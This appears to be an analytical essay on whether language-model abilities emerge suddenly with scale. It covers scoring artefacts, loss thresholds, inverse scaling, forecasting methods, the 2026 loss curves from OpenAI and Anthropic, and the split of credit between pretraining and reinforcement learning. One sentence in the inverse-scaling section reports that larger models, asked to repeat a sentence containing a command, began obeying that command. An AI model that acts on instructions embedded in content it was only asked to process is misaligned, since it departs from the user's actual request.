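The five smaller models in the Gopher family could rarely name a figure of speech, but the largest got half of them right. The smaller models' scores showed no sign of that jump, although their loss had been falling steadily. Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about whether such jumps are real and whether they can be predicted.

### Abilities that appear at a certain size

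*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". On a chart of score against training compute, the score stays near chance over a wide range of compute and then jumps well above it.

One example in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (2022) is a BIG-bench test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Smaller versions of GPT-3, spanning several orders of magnitude of training compute, scored close to zero. Scores rose sharply with the 13-billion-parameter version, which took about 2 × 10^22 operations to train. Google's LaMDA models followed the same pattern, with the rise at 68 billion parameters and 10^23 operations.

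GPT-3 failed WiC, a test of word meanings, and its creators suspected this was because it reads only from left to right. Chinchilla failed the test too. But PaLM, which also reads from left to right, beat chance at 540 billion parameters, with about eight times GPT-3's compute. Chance-level scores up to some size are therefore poor evidence that a method can't learn a task. Wei and colleagues listed dozens of BIG-bench tasks on which even the largest models did no better than chance, and had no way to tell which of them larger models would learn.

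"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" also reports that model size alone did not determine performance. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM did better than chance, while the larger GPT-3 and 137-billion-parameter LaMDA did not. The paper suggests that PaLM's training data might explain the difference.

### How scoring can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers mark the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10:

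| Accuracy per token | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.70 | 0.03 | 3 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

When accuracy per token rises from 0.8 to 0.95, an increase of less than a fifth, the score on whole answers rises more than fivefold. The number of wrong tokens, in the last column, falls in proportion to the error rate, without a jump. A small test exaggerates the jump in whole-answer scores. With 100 questions, a model in the top row would score zero about nine times out of ten and appear unable to do the task at all.

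janus had used the same arithmetic in 2021 to argue that a steady gain in reliability can amount to a new ability. Schaeffer and his co-authors used it to argue that nothing sudden had happened inside the model.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability could result from how answers are scored. It used four models of the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Performance on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition seemed to jump with size when an answer counted only if every digit was right. When the same outputs were scored by the number of wrong digits, performance improved smoothly. On a larger set of problems, even the smallest model got whole answers right more often than chance.

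The team applied the BIG-bench creators' measure of sudden breakthroughs to that benchmark and found possible jumps under at most 5 of 39 scoring metrics. Two metrics accounted for more than 92 percent of the jumps on a hand-checked list: exact match, and multiple choice, which gives a model a point only if it assigns the right option the highest probability. When the team scored the LaMDA models' multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, the jumps disappeared. The team also created jumps in image models, for instance by giving credit only when a network classified a whole set of handwritten digits correctly.

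The 92 percent is weaker evidence than it looks, because exact match and multiple choice are also very common ways to mark a test. The independence assumption is also false, as the paper acknowledges, and GPT-3's published addition scores suggest how badly it can fail. GPT-3 got 80 percent of three-digit sums right, or about 93 percent per digit. At that rate it should have got about 74 percent of four-digit sums and 69 percent of five-digit sums right, but it got about 25 and 9 percent. Its accuracy per digit fell as the sums got longer, so the formula's forecasts for longer sums would have been much too high.

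Still, the experiments show that some of the published jumps resulted from how the answers were scored. Schaeffer and his co-authors claim only this, and say that language models may have other abilities that really are emergent.

All-or-nothing scoring may also be appropriate, because an answer to a sum is useless if one digit is wrong, and a program with one wrong line may not run. As a user, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) felt that GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5, both released in late 2025, were only incrementally better than their predecessors but had crossed "an invisible capability line", beyond which many harder coding problems became solvable.

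A measure that improves smoothly does not always make an ability predictable, either. Wei and colleagues had already measured the loss on the correct answers for six emergent BIG-bench tasks, and found that it improved even in small models whose scores were flat. They noted that they still could not predict the model size at which the scores would rise.

### Thresholds in the loss

Model size is an awkward axis for charts of ability, because a small model trained on a lot of text can have a lower loss than a large one trained on little. Du, Zeng and colleagues plotted ability against loss instead in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and 28 smaller models on the same mixture. Models with the same loss got about the same scores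 on 12 tests, whatever their size.

On eight of the tests, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. The other four were the MMLU exams, a similar set of Chinese exams, the GSM8K word problems and a Chinese translation of those problems. On these, every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then scores climbed gradually.

Du and colleagues also answered the point about marking. On a question with four options, a model that knows nothing can give each option 25 percent, for a Brier score of

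(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

where lower is better. On both sets of exams, the models' Brier scores did improve before the threshold, but they got no better than 0.75. A smooth curve of Brier scores can thus show a model becoming less confident in wrong answers while it still has no idea which answer is right. This weakens the LaMDA result.

The evidence for thresholds is good for the exams but thinner for the word problems, because a model has to get several steps right to earn any credit and Du and colleagues didn't try a smoother score. The exam threshold might only mark the point where models learn to handle multiple choice, as seemed to happen in the Gopher family. But RACE, a reading test with the same format, improved from the start, so Du and colleagues think the difference comes from how hard the questions are.

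Another laboratory can't use the loss threshold of 2.2, because the loss depends on the training text and on how a model splits it into tokens. Du and colleagues also caution that there may be no further thresholds at lower losses.

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found that smoother scores were less helpful for forecasting than Schaeffer's earlier paper had suggested. They tracked individual questions from 12 multiple-choice tests across five families of models. On a test of school science, the probability that a model assigned to the right answer, out of everything it might write next, rose dependably with compute for about 90 percent of the questions (a correlation above 0.75). When they compared the right answer only with the other listed options, the share fell to 40 percent.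 The share was about as low for the Brier score and lower for plain accuracy.

The trouble comes from the wrong options, as in this made-up case:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Probability of the most tempting wrong answer | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Marked | Right | Wrong |

A larger model can give the right answer twice the probability that a smaller model does and still get the question wrong, because it gives a wrong answer an even higher probability. Predicting the score therefore requires predicting the probabilities of particular wrong answers, which the scaling laws don't cover.

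### Tasks on which larger models did worse

In 2022 a group of researchers offered prizes for tasks on which larger models do worse. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues report in *Inverse Scaling* (2023) that the contest drew 99 entries. The organisers tested the entries on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind that spanned five orders of magnitude of compute. They awarded 11 third prizes of $5,000, but did not award the second prizes or the $100,000 grand prize because no entry met the criteria for them.

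People find most of the winning tasks easy. One takes ordinary quiz questions and inserts "not", so that a model has to choose whether a beagle is not a type of dog or not a type of pigeon. Small models answer more or less at random, while larger ones follow the format but answer as if the "not" were missing, choosing "dog" with high confidence. McKenzie and colleagues think several tasks work this way, with larger models doing an easier task contained in the real one. In other tasks, larger models are more likely to repeat memorised text, better at reproducing mistakes that people make, or more easily misled by the examples in the prompt.

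If a hidden easy task is the cause, a still larger model might master the real one, and the trend would turn around. *Inverse Scaling* gives results for GPT-4 on some of the tasks, and OpenAI reported one more:

| Task | What the model has to do | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Modus Tollens | Accept that if P implies Q, and Q is false, P is false | Nearly perfect |
| Into the Unknown | Pick the new fact that would help answer a question | Did well |
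| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, whatever the outcome | Reversed the decline |
| Memo Trap | End a famous quotation with a different word | Below chance, and below every GPT-3 model |

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that six of the 11 trends turned upwards in the largest PaLM models. With one solved example added to the prompt, all 11 became either U-shaped or flat.

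Some of the original declines were less meaningful than they seemed. In the Modus Tollens set, the correct answer is always "Yes", so a small model that always answers "Yes" scores 100 percent without using any logic. Other trends went from improvement to decline. When the task was to repeat a sentence that contained a command, models first got better with size because they learned to copy, then got worse because they began to obey the command. Extrapolating from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted further improvement.

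*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 problems in common benchmarks on which larger models do worse, in model families of up to 405 billion parameters. A search through thousands of questions will turn up some such problems by chance, but the paper reports the same pattern in four separate families. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) studies how well models forecast real events. More capable models did better on yes-or-no questions, but worse when scored on the whole range of values they gave as possible, because they were overconfident. The paper finds no sign that this decline reverses in the largest models. It also shows that two respectable scoring rules can rank the same outputs in opposite orders, so the choice of score affects the direction of a trend as well as its sharpness.

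### Forecasting a score

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known successful forecast. OpenAI used models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute to predict GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code and GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of small Python programming problems. The loss prediction used a power law with a floor and was very accurate.

For HumanEval, OpenAI had each small model attempt the problems many times, which gives a pass rate for each problem even when the model usually fails. The average logarithm of the pass rate followed a power law in compute, C:

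−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

The team sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions of GPT-4's performance before training ended. The predictions were very accurate for the group shown in the report and nearly as accurate for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

OpenAI made this forecast of an ability in advance, and Schaeffer's point about small tests helps explain why it worked, since repeated attempts detect success rates that a single attempt would miss. But the method needs problems that every model in the fit solves at least once, so OpenAI left out the 15 hardest. It could predict how much better GPT-4 would do on problems that small models sometimes solved, but had no basis for predicting its performance on problems they never solved. The report says that "certain capabilities remain hard to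 predict".

Other developers have mostly predicted accuracy in two steps, as *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) describes. They first fit a curve from compute to a smooth quantity, such as the log-probability of the correct answers, and then a second curve from that quantity to accuracy. The paper proposes predicting accuracy directly from compute.

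In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Only 18 of them, or 39 percent, improved along a smooth curve that could be extrapolated. On the other 28, scores fell, changed direction, jumped, scattered widely or showed no trend.

The results also depended on the details of the experiment. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On a test of everyday situations, the two collections looked equally good when loss was measured on C4, but C4 looked better when loss was measured on computer code. On a test of answering questions in conversation, the same change reversed their ranking. Lourie and colleagues also found that three of ten tasks used by two research groups showed different trends in each group's results. Performance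 on one of these, a test of common sense, improved smoothly for one group but went up and down for the other.

The share of abilities that are predictable in principle may be higher than the 39 percent. In one case a trend seemed to be missing only because the models' losses covered too narrow a range, and the largest model in that group had just a billion parameters. Lourie and colleagues also say that better methods may solve some of these problems. Their result is compatible with the nearly straight line that Huang and colleagues found between compression and test scores, because that line used averages over several tests, which partly cancel out irregularities in single tasks.

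Methods have improved since. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network that predicts a model's later scores from its past scores and its losses on individual tokens. Over 66 tasks, its forecasts were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for the usual S-shaped curve. An average can hide the large errors that matter most here, since missing a 40-point jump on one task would add only 0.6 points to it. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), researchers had not tried the earlier methods on hard reasoning tests such as graduate-level science or olympiad programming.

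### Which ability at which loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its base models over several years. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about advanced AI, commented that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The HumanEval forecast is a partial exception, but it covered only one kind of task, on problems that much smaller models could sometimes solve. Yudkowsky seems to be right about the scale as a whole, and even Branwen had admitted as much in 2020.

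A forecaster in 2020 could have predicted GPT-3's loss quite closely from models a hundredth of its size, and could have guessed that its average score over many tests would rise. In 2026, a developer with a series of small models trained on the same kind of text can often predict a larger one's score on a particular test, provided the small ones already do better than chance. No published method predicts the loss at which an ability will appear if the small models don't show it at all.

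A smooth loss curve can't show which skills a model has learned, because the loss is an average over every token. Learning a skill may hardly change that average, as in Branwen's pronoun example, so a small drop in loss could come from many new skills or only from better guesses at surnames.

Which abilities a model learns first depends largely on its training text. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that models trained on the same mixture have similar abilities at the same loss, even when their architectures are varied at random. It also finds that the relationship between loss and ability is different for every task, and that ability sometimes falls as the loss improves. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that training after the pretraining stage can raise scores substantially with no change in pretraining compute. So far, the only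 way to find out which new ability comes with a given loss has been to train a model to that loss and test it.

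## Whether larger predictors by themselves produced the abilities of 2026

Testing a finished model shows what it can do, but not which part of its training produced those abilities. The systems that proved new theorems in 2026 differ from GPT-3 in at least three ways. Their developers used more compute for pretraining, found methods that reach a lower loss with the same compute, and added a long stage of reinforcement learning. According to the strong scaling hypothesis, the extra compute explains nearly all of the improvement.

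### A small model that people preferred to GPT-3

The value of post-training was already clear in early 2022. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI described InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 with three further training steps, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors wrote good answers to a range of prompts, and the team fine-tuned the model to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a second network to predict the rankings. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the second network scored more highly.

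Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. When InstructGPT also had 175 billion parameters, raters chose its answers 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good responses.

The raters judged which answer did what the user asked, so their preference for the small model doesn't show that post-training improves a model more than a hundredfold increase in size. A base model only continues text. Given a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might produce a list of similar requests, because a list is a plausible continuation. It could lose that comparison and still contain far more knowledge than the small model. Reinforcement learning lowered scores on some standard tests of reading and translation, and the team had to mix pretraining text back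 in to limit the drop.

The extra training also took little compute, about 60 petaflop/s-days for the largest model, or less than 2 percent of what GPT-3 had taken. A stage that brief can't have taught the model much of what it knew. InstructGPT shows that a predictor without this training makes a poor assistant, but the result is consistent with the view that the abilities come from pretraining.

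### The stall of 2024 and 2025

In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever, whom Branwen had counted among the believers in scale, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. A month later, at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, he said that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". He argued that compute keeps growing but the stock of human text can't keep up, because there is only one internet. This argument does not imply that a larger network with enough text would fail to reach a lower loss.

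OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. According to Karpathy, each half-step in the company's version numbers stood for roughly ten times as much pretraining compute, so the model was a fairly direct test of what size could still do. Its reception was lukewarm. OpenAI charged developers 30 times as much for input as it did for GPT-4o, and withdrew the model from its developer service within five months. These are some of the scores in its announcement, in percent:

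| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38.2 | 62.5 | 15.0 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |

GPT-4.5 did much better than GPT-4o on both the mathematics test and the factual test. It looked disappointing because o3-mini, a cheap model trained on rewards for correct answers, was far ahead in mathematics, although o3-mini was far behind on facts. In 2021, scaling up Gopher had similarly improved knowledge much faster than reasoning.

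GPT-4.5 is therefore poor evidence that larger predictors had stopped improving. OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve reasoning, so developers had less reason to pay for the next tenfold increase in pretraining.

### OpenAI's loss record

Outsiders could only guess whether the loss was still falling, because the companies kept their figures secret. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his company's. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, gave the losses of 13 base models on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code that the models had not trained on. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 nats per token and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model that was producing new mathematics had reached about 0.76. In perplexity, that is a fall from 2.7 to 2.5 and then to 2.1. (Code is more predictable than prose, so none of these figures can be set beside GPT-3's 1.73.)

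Pachocki's view is close to the compression argument. He thinks the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large amount of data.

Researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, fitted two joined straight lines to the losses, leaving out OpenAI's newest unreleased model. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The Swedish news site Techkoll (2026) reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* that METR now puts the speed-up at between four and ten times, depending on how the lines are fitted.

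The slower of METR's two lines averages over quite different periods. Most of the early fall in loss came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The loss then fell only from about 0.91 for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 0.902 for the base model of o3, released in April 2025. Mowshowitz points out that even GPT-5.2, almost three years after GPT-4, had barely improved on it. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

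Reports of a stall therefore had some basis, at least for OpenAI's main line of models. GPT-4.5 was the exception, with a loss of about 0.876. Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 compute law predicts an 11 percent drop in loss for ten times the compute, but GPT-4.5's loss was only about 4 percent below GPT-4's. A formula with a floor on the loss predicts a smaller drop than the 2020 law, but both kinds of formula were fitted to web text, while OpenAI measured loss on code, so the comparison is rough.

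The stall was temporary. Raschka takes the record as confirmation that pretraining had not plateaued and had only become boring compared with reinforcement learning, and for 2026 he is clearly right.

### Doubts about the curve

OpenAI acknowledges that its set of held-out code is small. It also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published losses may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 5 percent fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code as well as before would have the same total loss spread over fewer tokens, so its loss per token would rise from 0.91 to 0.96. An uncorrected change would therefore hide some progress around 2024 and make the later break look sharper than it was. It wouldn't explain a fall from 0.90 to 0.76 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer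 again.

The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it's possible. For example, developers may have been putting more code into their training data. Recent models would then improve faster on code than on anything else, and a test made of code would exaggerate their progress.

There is some evidence against this. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the losses of open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, all written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of losses were strongly correlated, and his results hardly changed with the choice of text. But these were other companies' models, and OpenAI may have shifted its training data towards code more than those companies did.

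Anthropic's losses are a better check. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published them from Claude 1 onwards in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), a reply to Pachocki. Each company uses its own test data, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. This makes it unlikely that the fall at OpenAI is purely an artefact, but it also suggests that the sevenfold figure is due in good part to OpenAI's slow start.

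### More compute or better methods

Under a power law, multiplying compute by the same factor every year never makes the loss fall faster, so a sudden speed-up needs another explanation. If the slow fall before 2026 came from compute growing fourfold a year, a developer would have to multiply compute by 4^7, or about 16,000, every year to make the loss fall seven times as fast by compute alone, which nobody did. Either OpenAI's pretraining compute had been growing far more slowly than fourfold a year, or better methods caused much of the speed-up.

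In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong argued that both larger training runs and other improvements contributed. gw cites Greg Brockman's remark that Spud, the code name of a base model from about March 2026, was two years of research coming to fruition at once, and adds that OpenAI was widely known to have failed to scale up pretraining during those years. In gw's account, once OpenAI solved that problem, it could apply a backlog of ordinary improvements and then use computers it already had for larger runs. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would leave room for such a run, since outside estimates put the largest ones at three to four months.

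gw presents this as the explanation to beat, without insisting that it's true. It accounts for the long flat stretch, for the date of the break and for the milder change at Anthropic, which had no such backlog to release. It also implies that 0.156 nats a year is a burst of catching up, so extending METR's steeper line for several years would be a mistake. Pachocki expects otherwise. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, he thinks a burst of advances in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

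Anthropic has given the best public evidence on how much compute recent models took. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations, and in many cases much less. That limit is about 320 times the compute used for GPT-3 and about five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the figure includes post-training. McCandlish also said that many recent gains came from better algorithms and not only from more compute, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

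Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that "most" allows for the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, having used more compute. So the disclosure doesn't show that the best systems took little compute to train. But Branwen's 2020 extrapolation assumed a thousand times GPT-3's compute, and many 2026 models got well past GPT-4 with less than a third of that.

This finding doesn't fully support either side. A better training recipe still improves the predictor, and Branwen had denied only that progress would need a deep new idea. Yet if making predictors larger had been enough, the 2020 recipe with more compute would have produced the same abilities, and no developer appears to have found that the best way to spend its money. Hestness and colleagues' finding that better designs lower the whole scaling line describes the situation rather well, though the designs account for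 more of the progress than the researchers expected.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

Pretraining loss leaves out everything that happens to a model afterwards. To show how much that is, Kaplan set the losses beside a single score for each model's general ability. He used Anthropic's internal version of a scale described in Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index*, which works rather like a chess rating. It assumes that each model has one capability, c, and each test has a difficulty, d, and a slope, s, and that the expected score on a test follows an S-shaped curve:

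expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (c − d)))

A model whose capability matches a test's difficulty should get half of it right. By fitting these numbers to many models and many tests at once, Epoch can compare models that never took the same tests. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
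|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting code, but they score 22 points apart on Epoch's scale. The best models gain about 16.6 points a year on that scale, so the gap equals about 16 months of progress. GPT-4.5, the larger predictor, scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o. Anthropic's models show a similar but smaller difference, with Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scoring 130, 133 and 140 despite having nearly the same loss.

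The comparison is confounded because GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 also had post-training, and o3 writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. Lorica credits much of the difference to reinforcement learning. That is hard to dispute, but part of the effect of that training is to teach a model to use more compute on each question. The result also depends on the choice of tests, and GPT-4.5 would have done better on an index made up entirely of factual questions.

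Even so, the table is the clearest evidence against the strict form of the strong scaling hypothesis. Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI's predictors hardly improved, and its largest gains came from training on reward, which Silver and Sutton had said was missing.

Reinforcement learning still depends on the predictor, because a model has to succeed now and then before there is anything to strengthen. A network as weak as GPT-2 would almost never solve an olympiad problem, so rewarding its correct answers would teach it almost nothing. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared open models before and after such training. The reward-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models solved as many problems or more when each model had many attempts. In those models, at least,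 the training had made existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones.

That experiment used fairly small models and short training, so it can't establish what happened inside o3. Dependability is also important, as janus argued in 2021. A base model that finds a proof once in a thousand attempts, but can't identify the successful attempt, hasn't provided a usable proof.

Branwen's looser version of the hypothesis, in which a giant predictor sits inside an agent that learns from reward, fits this evidence better than the strict version, and the systems of 2026 look much like what it describes. The evidence also gives some support to the weak scaling hypothesis, since a learning method had to come first. But that method was already known and only had to be applied to a language model, and nobody had to invent any of the separate modules that Branwen thought DeepMind would need.

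Pachocki also proposed that developers use figures like his to set shared limits on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan replied that a limit on loss alone would miss the gains from reinforcement learning, and that developers could make the loss look worse without weakening the model. He added that such a limit would lead them to shift their effort to reinforcement learning, which may be less safe.

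### Dividing the credit

Ivanov estimated how much of the recent progress came from something other than better prediction. He fitted an equation to 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. The equation predicts a model's score on Epoch's index from its base model's loss and its release date, and it accounted for 90 percent of the variation in scores. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models were improving by 13.3 points a year, so about 52 percent of their progress would have happened with no improvement in loss, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 percent.

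The other half is an upper limit on what scale contributed in this group. The true contribution was probably smaller, because the developers lowered their losses partly through better methods. The release date is a proxy for everything else that changed, including training on material that resembles the tests. All 19 were reasoning models, so the calculation also leaves out the improvement from models like GPT-4o to models like o3. Ivanov doubts that the figure would be the same for the leading closed models.

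The timing of the speed-ups also suggests that reinforcement learning contributed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, in three of four measures of ability. OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat in those years.

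nostalgebraist, the sceptic of 2021, has since broken the index down by company. He writes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the speed-up of 2024 belonged to OpenAI alone. Anthropic's models show no change then, but they sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. Many people attributed the later change to AI agents helping with AI research. nostalgebraist thinks it more likely that each company sped up once, when it began reinforcement learning on a large scale. The data for a single company are sparse, as he says, but his explanation needs only one cause for both events.

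If a lower loss brings new abilities, OpenAI's steep fall in loss since February 2026 should have produced a matching jump in its scores, but neither Epoch's index nor METR's shows one. On 5 December three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, offered a possible reason, which Techkoll describes. Models differ in how good a predictor they start from and in how well they turn extra output into better answers. Gains in using extra output could have kept scores rising while the loss was flat. If those gains then slowed as the loss began to fall, scores would have kept rising at much the same rate.

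They present this as a hypothesis. If it's right, better predictors contributed more to the abilities of 2026 than to those of 2025, because prediction began improving faster than reinforcement learning. Anthropic's newest results at least show prediction and capability improving together. Its loss curve ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and the last has both a much lower loss and a clearly higher capability score than Fable 5.2, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A more direct test would be to give these models the hardest problems before any reinforcement learning, with many attempts at each, and count how often they succeed.
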